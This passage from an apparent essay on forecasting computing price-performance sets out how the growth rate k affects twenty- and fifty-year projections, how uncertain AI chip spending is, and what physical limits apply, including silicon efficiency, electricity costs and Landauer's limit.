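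Growth in total computing capacity also depends on budgets. AI chip sales have grown 2.5x a year only since 2024, and they grew much faster before that. With less than three years of data at the current rate, a forecast more than about three years ahead depends mostly on a guess about future spending.

Over twenty years, the same fall in k would make price-performance 30 times lower than expected, almost as much as the random variation for transistors (a factor of 37). A single trend line is misleading over this period, even with an error range, so it is better to calculate the result for several values of k. Price-performance grows about 100-fold at k = 0.23, 3,000-fold at 0.40 and 90,000-fold at 0.57. The past gives no strong reason to exclude any of these values, but the highest is hard to believe without a new technology because chips could reach silicon's efficiency limit in the early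 2040s.

The trend alone is weak support for a forecast fifty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond mention evidence that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, and physics is a better guide over that period. At k = 0.40, price-performance would double 29 times in fifty years. If chips became free, it would double only about three and a half times, because buyers would still have to pay for electricity. The other 25 or so doublings would require better energy efficiency or cheaper power, and efficiency can double only about 24 times before an ordinary 16-bit multiplication reaches Landauer's limit. Fifty more years at the present rate would therefore require computers that avoid erasing information, much cheaper electricity, or both.
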